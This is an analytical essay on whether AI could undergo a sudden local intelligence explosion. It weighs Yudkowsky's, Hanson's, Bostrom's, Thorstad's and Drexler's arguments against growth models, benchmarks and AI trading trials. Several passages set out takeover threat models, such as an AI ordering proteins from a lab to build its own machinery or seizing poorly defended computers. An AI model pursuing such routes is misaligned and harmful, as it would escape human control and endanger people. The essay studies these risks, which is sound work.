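Some writers expect a sudden local jump in AI capability without a loop of self-improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* bases this on the belief that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which nobody has discovered yet and which, once discovered, would need very little further research to become dangerous. The essay describes this belief as unusual, and the path it predicts as very different from how language models have developed.

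Yudkowsky and Soares think the jump is fairly likely, and in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* they warn that AI development could get out of control quietly, inside one laboratory, once AIs can do all AI research. But their central claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, no longer depends on the jump. It requires only that AIs keep improving, at whatever pace, until they surpass us.

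### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. This progress would come from the combined research of all AI systems, whoever owns them, so it doesn't depend on one dominant system. The dangers they list include takeover by an AI, or by the people who control one, but also some, such as new weapons, that could arise among many evenly matched systems.

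To convey how fast change could come, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In this scenario, people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They expect human decisions to be the weak point because people would think no faster than before.

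Their estimate starts from trends in early 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given performance to a third each year. The cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5 times a year. Together, the last two trends would let developers run 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent. Once AI systems do as much research as people do, total research effort grows mainly at the faster AI rate.

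They do not assume that 25-fold annual growth will last. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers, and AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

To turn research effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow a formula from growth economics:

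*g* = *αS*^*λ*^*A*^−*β*^.

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. *λ* is set at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace. *β* is set at 2.4 because each advance makes the next one harder. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

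Making progress ten times as fast requires 21.5 times as much effort, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. Effort must also grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up with rising difficulty, which is another 29-fold increase over the decade and brings the total to a little over 600-fold. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which thinking alone cannot supply. The increase in their conservative scenario is a thousand times larger than that, and they calculate that without the allowance it would bring more than three hundred years of progress in ten years.

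This large margin depends on the shape of the formula. A footnote gives an alternative suggested by Phil Trammell. In it, researchers first take the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel, and later recruits find less and less to do until some experiment ends. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case is then no longer clear. Both formulas can fit the past, when research effort grew by a few per cent a year, but nobody has observed a ten-million-fold increase.

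### Waiting for exchanges and factories

A member of the Jane Street audience raised the same difficulty with an example from his own work. However smart the machine was, he said, it would have to interact with the world to take it over. To make all the money in the world, it would have to deal with every exchange and learn the bugs in each one's protocol. His own firm did this by phoning the exchanges' staff and asking them. A machine a million times smarter would still have to move at the exchanges' speed. To conquer the world by war, it would need mines and factories, and he said a tank factory takes a long time to build "no matter how fast you can think."

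Yudkowsky answered with a story about two aliens who have never seen a biological intelligence and are watching the first humans from a spaceship. One is unimpressed and says humans will never grow new limbs, make honey or spit venom, because they cannot direct their ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells that make proteins. But humans built factories without directing their ribosomes, and did so in far less time than natural selection had needed to produce ribosomes. A superintelligence could likewise build its own infrastructure without relying on ours.

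He also gave a concrete route, in which a machine that understood how proteins fold could email a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory and have the proteins back in 72 hours, as the first step towards building its own machinery. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, those three days would be thousands of years, and he expected it to find something quicker. When the audience member asked whether the two speakers agreed, Hanson said that they agreed on the answer but framed it differently. He said he would respect any box with as much mental capacity as the rest of civilisation, and his question was how it came to have that capacity.

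Yudkowsky's reply is more convincing for factories than for exchanges. A system might build its own workshop, but the money on an exchange belongs to other traders, and no one can win it faster than those traders are willing to trade. If the system built a new exchange, it would have no one to trade with until people moved there. A system seeking power would probably do better to leave exchanges alone.

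As for factories, the story shows that a new kind of mind can find a way around old machinery, but not how long that takes. Yudkowsky himself dated the rise of human intelligence to fifty thousand years ago, and factories are a few centuries old. Getting from one to the other was fast compared with natural selection, but far too slow for an AI trying to take over the world. Humans also started with hands, whereas an AI would need robots, or people willing to work for it.

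In the laboratory example, how long the work takes depends on how many experiments must be done one after another. Ten rounds of 72 hours take a month, but a thousand take more than eight years, however much the machine thinks in between. Part of the example has since come true, because AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. This did not lead to new infrastructure, but predicting a natural protein's shape is much easier than designing a working machine out of proteins.

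Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that minds a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Their example is a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

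However, they argue that a clever researcher can shrink the remaining hour too, by finding answers in old data, running many rough tests at once, or building a device that works whichever theory is true. They cite the Human Genome Project, which used better methods to map most of the genome in its final two years and finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan. That is a modest saving. The faster progress at the end is better evidence, but the researchers had spent the earlier years developing those methods.

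MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a high-tech factory now takes one to three years to build, though Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months. If automated factories used three quarters of their capacity to build copies of themselves, and each copy took two years, their number would double about every two and a half years and grow a thousandfold in 25 years. They expect growth to become much faster, and point out that fruit flies can double their mass in under a week.

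Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such biological comparisons weak evidence on their own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds it quite plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they automate AI research. But hardly anyone has worked out how long a given number of such AIs would need to develop a particular technology. The group could name only one public attempt, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system built by robots, which he estimates could double in size within weeks. If studies of other technologies gave similar answers, Yudkowsky's reply would be much stronger.

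### Do good ideas run out first?

Thorstad objects to an earlier step in the argument, the loop of self-improvement. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Chips kept doubling in capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold. He expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because the difficulty comes from the problem itself, regardless of who is working on it.

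Thorstad also argues that Bostrom assumes the growth he needs to prove. In Bostrom's model, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom supports this with a thought experiment in which a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with the history of chips and software. But effort was not constant over that history, since it rose eighteenfold. Chip capacity is also different from intelligence. It grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also warns against extending steep curves. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, and the actual figure this year is a little over eight billion.

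This is a serious problem for Bostrom's equation, which gives only exponential growth if recalcitrance is constant and slower growth if it rises. Thorstad's evidence on performance is less convincing. For example, he reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, and whether progress looks slow depends on which measure is used.

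The best reply to the fishing argument is that although ideas get harder to find, research effort may grow faster than the difficulty. Chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. In a software loop, better AI would supply the extra research. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, progress speeds up only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software. Most inventions don't meet this condition. The photocopier helped Xerox's engineers design better photocopiers, but the effect died out almost at once. Technology as a whole doesn't meet it either, since on the values of *λ* and *β* above, doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 24 per cent.

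Software may be an exception. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling research effort generally more than doubled performance in several kinds of software. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even, which is much lower than Good's "unquestionably" implies but much higher than Thorstad allows. They also see a lot of room for improvement, because by their rough estimate language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood.

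Their forecast of a century of progress in a decade does not depend on that loop, and its formula already accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Millions of copies of a system a few such jumps past human ability could together have a very large effect, even if no single project gained the runaway lead that Bostrom describes.

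## The case that competition would limit any single system

Hanson accepts most of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom say about the total effect of AI. At the start of his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he called machine intelligence a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, and thought it more likely than not to arrive within a century. In a March 2023 blog post, *AI Risk Again*, he writes that if past trends continue, the world economy will go from doubling every fifteen years to doubling every few months or faster within the next few centuries. He thinks AI is the most likely cause.

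Hanson has also designed insurance for workers against such a change. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* suggests a trigger such as labour force participation falling from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years. A fund would split a diversified portfolio into two claims. Workers would buy the claim that pays only if this happens by a set date, and investors would buy the one that pays only if it doesn't. Hanson probably wouldn't have designed this scheme if he expected AI to matter only about as much as trading software.

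Hanson rejects the idea of a local intelligence explosion, in which a machine that one person with ordinary tools can usually beat becomes able to take over the world within weeks. In 2008 he put the chance of something like this at under 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

A project that spends a billion dollars a year in a world economy of $110 trillion accounts for about one part in 110,000 of the total. To equal everyone else combined, it must double in size about 17 more times than they do. To do that in six weeks, it would need one of those extra doublings every two and a half days. Hanson asks how one project could manage this when everyone else is also trying to innovate and better software speeds up their work too.

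### Nowhere in particular to improve

Hanson starts by defining intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. He thinks this ability comes from a large collection of modules, which are parts of a brain or program that each handle some kind of subtask.

One objection is that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, as if they had more of some single ingredient. Hanson replies that the same pattern would appear if the modules varied independently, as long as each task used many of them. Suppose there are 100 modules whose quality varies independently and to the same degree, and each task draws on 50 at random. Two tasks will share about 25 modules, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5.

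If Hanson is right, a system would need thousands of better modules to innovate far better than people in every area. He doubts that a project as large as those that produced the first nuclear weapons or rockets could build so many.

He compares a mind with New York City. The city is enormously productive because many people, firms and buildings have adapted to one another, so an architect with a few brilliant ideas could not build a better one in a field. Industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in different places. He imagines that someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming, and that it would involve iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square while everyone bowed.

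Yudkowsky thinks that whatever finds and builds the modules can itself be improved. His main evidence is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. In the 2008 exchange he also argued that the quality of a search matters much more than the amount of material it uses. Evolution tests designs by growing whole populations of animals, which together weigh millions of times more than a human brain, yet people invented the gun, which is a better weapon than the paws evolution gave lions.

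The blacksmith example illustrates Hanson's view well but is weak evidence for it, because the example assumes that intelligence resembles industry. Today's general models count somewhat against his view. A single model improves at translation, programming and medicine as it grows and trains on more data, without its developers building a separate module for each.

### Innovation in small pieces

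Even if a project could improve intelligence as a whole, Hanson would expect it to do so gradually rather than through "lumpy" progress, in which a few huge advances account for most of the gain. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he says that most innovation consists of many little improvements and an occasional bigger one. He gives the example of the best locomotives, whose speed and energy efficiency have risen a little unevenly since about 1800, with the largest jumps making up a small part of the total rise. Academic citations follow a similar pattern in every field, with the most-cited papers receiving a fairly small share of all citations.

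Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump, meaning an unusually large single advance, but he thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he saw, for example, single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence of important differences in architecture between human and other primate brains.

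The citation evidence is poor because citations measure how much attention a paper gets from researchers. A paper that doubles the performance of every system in its field could get no more citations than a useful survey. Locomotives are a better case because the measure is performance. But a faster locomotive doesn't design the next one, so the history of locomotives is weak evidence about a machine that can design its successor.

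Yudkowsky made a broader version of this complaint in 2008. He argued that a trend is safe to extend as long as whatever produces it stays the same. Chips improved steadily for decades, but human engineers designed them throughout. If those engineers thought a million times faster, he would expect progress to speed up, though he didn't claim to know by how much. He asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the long historical series of growth rates failed to continue. Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half, which is substantial doubt given how heavily his case relies on history.

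*Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes Hanson's objection that his opponents assume a "lumpy conceptual essence to 'betterness'". It replies that Yudkowsky claims to derive this from general principles, whereas Hanson calls it a postulate. Some ideas do reorganise a great deal at once. In the 1950s Malcolm McLean, an American trucking magnate, began sending freight in standard metal boxes. Ships, lorries and cranes already existed, but the boxes changed world trade. However, ports had to rebuild, shippers had to agree on sizes, and rival lines were soon carrying containers too.

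A project could still dominate through small improvements if it made ten thousand of them in a month and nobody else got hold of them. Hanson therefore needs a reason why the project could not keep them to itself.

### UberTool

In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine being venture capitalists considering a plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another. Tool A is useful for making a better B, B for making a better C, and C for making a better A. UberTool plans to spend millions repeating this cycle. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

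Robin Hanson argues that loops in which tools help improve one another are common and usually run out quickly. He counts no more than three in human history that lasted long enough to change the growth rate of the world economy much. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that UberTool, Hanson's hypothetical company built on such a loop, would need an innovation on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He added that he would distrust a company that believed it had one and still talked about return on investment.

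Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. His skilled team worked on this for years, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century well before almost everyone else and had a plan for using it to improve itself, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed.

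Good tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ideas, and the small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. Hanson doesn't think Engelbart missed a key idea, and he doubts that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped the team much. Using its tools did not even make the team radically more productive at improving them.

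Yudkowsky thinks the loop was too weak. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document, but it doesn't change the engineer's brain, which does most of the thinking. An AI that improves AI does change the part that thinks. This seems right as an account of why Engelbart's team didn't take off, and it limits how much the case can show about AI. It doesn't answer the point about thousands of small insights, which an AI project would also need and would have to generate alone or get from outside.

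### Leaks, revenue and secrecy

Secrecy puts a project at a disadvantage. A project that sells nothing has no revenue to fund its growth, but selling a product lets rivals study it. A secretive project can still buy what others sell, but it loses whatever it would have gained by exchanging ideas with them.

An invented example shows how much leaks matter. Let *x* be the natural logarithm of the leader's productivity divided by everyone else's. The leader's own research adds *a* to *x* each month, while rivals copy some of it and close a fraction *ℓ* of the gap. Then

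d*x*/d*t* = *a* − *ℓx*,

and the gap settles at *x* = *a*/*ℓ*. The billion-dollar project above would need *x* to reach 11.6 to match the rest of the world on its original budget. If rivals close the gap at a rate of a fifth a month, *a* must be about 2.3, so the project must improve tenfold each month relative to what its rivals achieve unaided. If they close it at a fiftieth a month, an improvement of about 26 per cent a month is enough.

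Yudkowsky would reject both constants. He expects *a* to rise as the system improves, and he expects a careful project to leak very little. He points out that trading firms keep their methods secret. Renaissance Technologies is an example, because its Medallion fund could hardly have kept up its returns for three decades if competitors had learned how it worked. Secrecy also need not reduce a trading firm's revenue, because the firm can earn money without showing customers a product they might take apart.

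The size of its markets kept Medallion small, but that would not limit a system that could turn to other work. The fund therefore supports Hanson's argument less than it first appears to, because leaks had little to do with why it did not dominate the economy.

Still, Renaissance kept only one layer of its technology secret. It used computers, networks and exchanges that others had built, and both it and its competitors benefited whenever other companies improved them. An AI project that outgrew the rest of the world would need to pull ahead in most of those layers too. Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that AI projects would gain little from trading with one another, because knowledge learned by one design would be useless to another. That was more plausible then than it is now, when rival developers build models in broadly similar ways.

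### What decides how far ahead the winner gets

Hanson also listed factors that affect how much better the best competitor is than the rest, using firms that make lawnmowers or mobile phones as his example. The table groups most of these factors.

| | Widens the gap | Narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Resources** | Competitors start with unequal means; past wins make the next win easier; the first to arrive can cheaply seize and defend something valuable | Competitors own large shares in one another, so they share more information |
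| **Design** | Quality depends on a few crucial choices; competitors work for a long time before anyone tests the results | Quality depends on many small choices |
| **Information** | Laws stop competitors from sharing designs or inputs | Ideas leak; shared standards make leaked ideas easier to use |
| **Market** | Small differences in quality decide who sells; users want whatever other users have | Firms buy inputs from each other; each can serve a different niche; regulators act against monopolies |

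The number of competitors works both ways, since a larger field puts the winner further ahead of the average but closer to the runner-up.

Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own. He considered "recursivity" the most important, meaning how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. He thought this, together with the advantage that earlier wins give, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't. He also observed that many competitors can use the same good design, whereas an AI that seized the internet's poorly defended computers could keep other AIs off them. He expected competitors with similar values to share more, and AI projects with different values to be less generous than Engelbart was with the mouse.

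Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why past success should help an AI more than it helps a human team with good tools. So the two men agree on nearly all the factors and disagree about the size of this one. The list is therefore more useful for following the dispute than for settling it. Several of the other factors have changed since 2008, especially the cost of the computers that a serious competitor needs.

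### Brains, farms and factories

In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson calls the arrival of humans, farming and industry the three biggest innovations in human history, and allows that each may have resulted from a single underlying innovation. But each time, large parts of the existing world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest.

In his 2008 posts, Hanson distinguished more sharply between early and later transitions. Some very old ones were extremely unequal. Our form of life seems to have removed every trace of any other, and humans displaced their nearest rivals. The transitions to farming and industry left much more for those who came second. Hanson attributes this mainly to information leaking more easily, helped by shared standards. Our relatives could not gain human brains by observing humans, but a hunter could learn to plant wheat from a neighbour, and other countries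 could buy British machines and hire British mechanics.

Software is easy to copy, which groups AI with farming and industry in this comparison. But if the advantage lies in the mind itself, and its owner doesn't let anyone copy it, AI looks more like the arrival of humans. Yudkowsky asked Hanson what separated Engelbart from the two successful takeovers, and added that he did not mean farming or industry.

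What counts as "large parts of the world" is also flexible. Humans may have begun as a few thousand individuals in one region of Africa, and industry began among a few million people in Britain. Each group was a small part of the world at the time, and looks large only beside one AI laboratory. The later cases do show that followers can do well if they have time to copy. Followers had decades to copy British industry, but they would have very little time to copy an AI that improved in weeks, unless AI sped up their copying too.

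### The exception for copied brains

Hanson thinks one route, whole brain emulation, might plausibly let a single project jump ahead. An emulation would be a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain that behaved as the person does. In 2008 he expected emulations to come before AI that programmers wrote by hand, probably in two to six decades.

The jump happens because an emulation that almost works is nearly useless. A model that gets most of the connections right might produce only noise, while a slightly more accurate one might be able to do a lawyer's job. The first project to cross this threshold could copy its emulated workers at once. Evolution has already made the thousands of better modules that the project would otherwise have to invent, and the scan transfers them all to a machine.

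Brain emulation needs good scans, accurate models of brain cells and enough computing power, and how suddenly it arrived would depend on which of these came last. If computing power came last, the first emulations would cost more than the people they replaced, and everyone could watch the price fall. If the cell models came last, one team might finish them unexpectedly, when there were already plenty of cheap computers to run the emulations.

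Developers train the most capable AI so far on data, so it is neither an emulation nor a hand-written program. But Hanson's exception may apply to more than emulation, because he allows for a sudden lead wherever a nearly finished technology is worth little and the finished one is worth a great deal. An AI that could do every part of a researcher's job except one that takes its human colleagues weeks might bring its owner very little benefit until it learned that part.

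### What Hanson has changed

Hanson has revised some of his supporting claims but kept his main conclusion almost unchanged. When Bostrom's book came out in 2014, Hanson wrote that in nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. In *Foom Update*, in May 2022, he acknowledged that, judging by recent systems, architecture seemed to have a substantial influence on performance, though not clearly more than in most earlier AI. He noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and that they did almost nothing to improve themselves. He took both as weak evidence against a local explosion.

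In 2008 he suggested that the transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. In 2023 he described a slower transition of about a decade and doublings every few months or faster. He thinks a decade is plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal that an AI doesn't do what its owners want.

He has predicted timing badly. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AI able to do nearly everything people do was at least a century away, perhaps several, relying on experienced researchers who said they were nowhere close. Given what general models can already do, a century looks much too long. This is a reason to trust him less on how near such AI was, but it has little bearing on whether one project would build it far ahead of the others.

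*AI Risk Again* adds further conditions for a takeover. The winning system must keep its key innovation from rivals throughout the explosion, pursue its own plans instead of serving as a tool, and stay coordinated after suddenly growing larger than the world economy. The coordination point is the weakest, because large firms struggle when employees have their own aims, whereas training can adjust every part of a neural network towards the same objective. Millions of AI copies might have more trouble coordinating, but their developer could still retrain all of them.

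More recently Hanson has concentrated on why people fear AI. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) objected that the argument about unpredictable values in Yudkowsky and Soares's book would apply to any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including human ones. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* quotes his suggestion that the best single explanation of who worries is that some people "other" the AIs more, treating them as alien and threatening because they differ from us. He returned to the theme in *Don't Other AIs*, a September 2026 post. Even if he is right, people's motives for worrying about a local explosion are not evidence about whether one project could outgrow the world.

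### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single dominant mind. One might translate documents, another design proteins and a third look for faults in the designs. Some services would develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, but no one system would need broad goals of its own.

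Drexler accepts that AI could improve AI very quickly, but he thinks the improvement would come from the whole process of research and development, where people already use software to design chips, generate data and test programs. As AI takes over more of these steps, progress speeds up without any one program having to rewrite itself. A customer who wanted a new drug would hire a set of AI services for a limited time, and other services would check their work.

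This resembles Hanson's picture, and Hanson told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. But Drexler mainly describes how an AI system is organised, while Hanson describes how innovation spreads between competitors. Although Hanson's emulations would be agents with human desires, he would still expect competition among their owners to keep any one of them small. Drexler's services could be obedient tools, but one company could still own every service that mattered, so his design by itself puts no limit on *s*, as defined earlier.

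Yudkowsky's objection to the many-modules view also applies here, because a single mind that understands the whole problem may beat specialists who pass parts of it to one another. Drexler answers that people can get broad ability by combining services, without putting it all in one agent. General models complicate both positions, since one set of trained parameters can supply dozens of the services on Drexler's list, and the customer decides whether to give it a bounded task or an open-ended goal.

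## Does one general ability beat many specialised ones?

How fast a general model could overtake narrow systems depends on how much extra work each new field takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 fields and that engineers need 100 person-years to beat the best narrow system in any one of them. If nothing they learn in one field helps in the next, they need 100,000 person-years in total. If they can instead spend 20,000 person-years building an ability that every field uses, and then only two more on each field, they need 22,000. In the second case, narrow systems would remain ahead for years while engineers built the shared ability, and then the general model would overtake them in one field after another in quick succession.

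Yudkowsky expects something like the second case, while Hanson, who thinks of intelligence as a large stock of modules, expects something more like the first. A mixture is also possible, because a single training process could produce many quite separate modules.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about fifteen years after the 2008 debate, collects what each man predicted. Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as clever as a person's. He also thought that any system able to replace a human biology researcher would need a whole mind, which could learn other jobs too. His views would have led someone to expect broad systems that needed little hardware or human knowledge. Someone who believed Hanson would have expected many small improvements and a need for a great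 deal of both, and would probably have been surprised by one program that could translate, write code and prove theorems.

### Physics problems and freelance jobs

The most impressive recent results are in mathematics. AI agents, which are models with software that lets them use tools, have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by showing that smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time under the standard equations. They have also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns connected paths through a random grid. No model could have memorised these proofs, because nobody had written them. But a computer can check a proof, so developers can give a model endless practice with reliable marking, whereas most work can't be checked this way.

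In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 50 theoretical physics problems from eleven areas. They asked specialists for problems from current research whose answers were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The agents could search the web and run programs, but got no hints.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for about $2.30 each on average, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. The best open-weight model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 (anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters). The markers at first judged several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the specialists' own solutions.

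No physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems, but breadth is weaker evidence for a shared ability than it looks, because a model that had learned the eleven areas separately would be just as broad. When Chandra and colleagues switched off web search, Astra still solved 46 problems and the other agents' scores changed little. The researchers infer that the models have memorised much of the physics literature, which is the kind of stock of knowledge Hanson had in mind.

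Models can't solve the problems from memory alone, however. One problem requires adapting a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Two of the weaker agents found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. The stronger agents had access to the same paper and worked out what had to change. The test therefore measures whether a model can adapt a known method to a new case, and the best models almost always can.

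It doesn't measure whether agents can choose a problem worth solving. The physicists report, from experience rather than measurement, that agents asked for new problems dwell on details people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Agents had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026, and weak judgement about problems would help explain why.

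The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on paid freelance work. It uses past work bought from freelancers in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The 240 projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. An agent gets the client's original brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work and the work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did. The index excludes physical work and projects that require talking to the client.

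In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that by November 2026 the model of that name succeeded on 41.3 per cent. A rise that large in thirteen months would be very surprising if each type of job had needed its own long programme of engineering. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9 per cent, and Fable 5.2 also beat it on every other test in Anthropic's table, from reading charts to controlling simulated robots. A shared ability would explain this pattern, but so would Anthropic working on all those skills at once, and outsiders can't easily tell which it was.

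In the same table, GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8 per cent on the freelance projects, although it had solved nearly all the physics problems. The two percentages are not directly comparable, but most people would find it far easier to become a competent video editor than to master eleven areas of theoretical physics, whereas Astra does better at the physics. Whatever abilities these models use across tasks do not make them equally good at everything, so some narrow systems could keep their advantage long after others have lost it.

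### Who predicted better in 2008

The review of the 2008 debate judges Hanson's record slightly better overall. The table gives its main verdicts.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, lead to machine intelligence? | No | It is promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or copied brains? | AI | Copied brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
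| Can one AI project use what another has learned? | Hardly | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | A good design can skip much of it | Yes | Unclear, leaning to Hanson |
| Where does progress come from? | A few deep insights | Many small ones | Hanson, on one reading |

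Some readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that two language models still cannot directly exchange what they know, and that one can only train on the other's output. Another gave Yudkowsky a clear win on how general AI designs have turned out to be, and Hanson a clear win on computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. The second commenter's division is more useful here, because most of the points Hanson wins concern whether one small project could get ahead alone and have much less to do with whether ability carries over between tasks.

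Yudkowsky has since said that Hanson's view implied that something like GPT-3, an early general language model, should not exist. This criticism seems fair. Yudkowsky also said he had argued for this kind of generality at the time, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports finding only his claim that human-level AI would be broad. He had not clearly predicted that a simple design would be enough.

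Yudkowsky's best example of AI progress without human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 reached superhuman strength at Go within days without studying any human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without such knowledge. In Go, a program can play itself millions of times, and the rules always determine who won. Nobody has built a broad, general model through self-play alone. Developers train general models on a significant fraction of everything people have written, and they choose the mixture carefully.

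The evidence so far fits the mixed case best. In the opening example's terms, the shared ability exists, but other people did most of the 20,000 person-years of work, which is stored in books, papers and code. This has made general models expensive to build but cheap to extend. It also means rival developers start from much the same writing.

### General models as traders

In 2023 Bloomberg announced a language model for finance with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial. Researchers soon found that OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no such specialisation, was much more accurate at answering questions about company accounts. GPT-4 was also trained with far more computing power, so we can't tell how much of its lead came from being general. Still, Bloomberg's advantage in financial data was not enough to keep its model ahead.

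Several groups have now let general models trade, which is a different task from reading accounts. The startup Nof1 runs a contest called Alpha Arena, and Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes its first season, which used cryptocurrency contracts. A Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) covers a later round with American technology stocks, in which eight models each traded under four sets of instructions. 吳's *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數* (2026) reports on Rallies Arena, a similar contest with simulated money.

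Researchers have run longer trials. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models Chinese share prices with the names and dates hidden. Klement (2026) reports some of the returns in *AI cannot pick stocks*. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade shares in 56 large American companies in replays of three periods. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe agents that their company runs for its users.

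| Trial | Length | Money and costs | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | 17 days, 2025 | Real, $10,000 per model, exchange fees | From +22% to −63%; two of six models gained | None |
| Alpha Arena, technology stocks | Two weeks, 2025 | Real, $10,000 per model and contest | Six of 32 results profitable; about a third of all the money lost | None |
| Rallies Arena | Six months, to August 2026 | Simulated, $100,000 per model | From +78% to −28% | S&P 500: about +13% |
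| Zhu's Chinese shares | 548 trading days, 2024–2026 | Simulated; 0.05% to buy, 0.15% to sell | From +85% to −24% | Chinese index: +37% |
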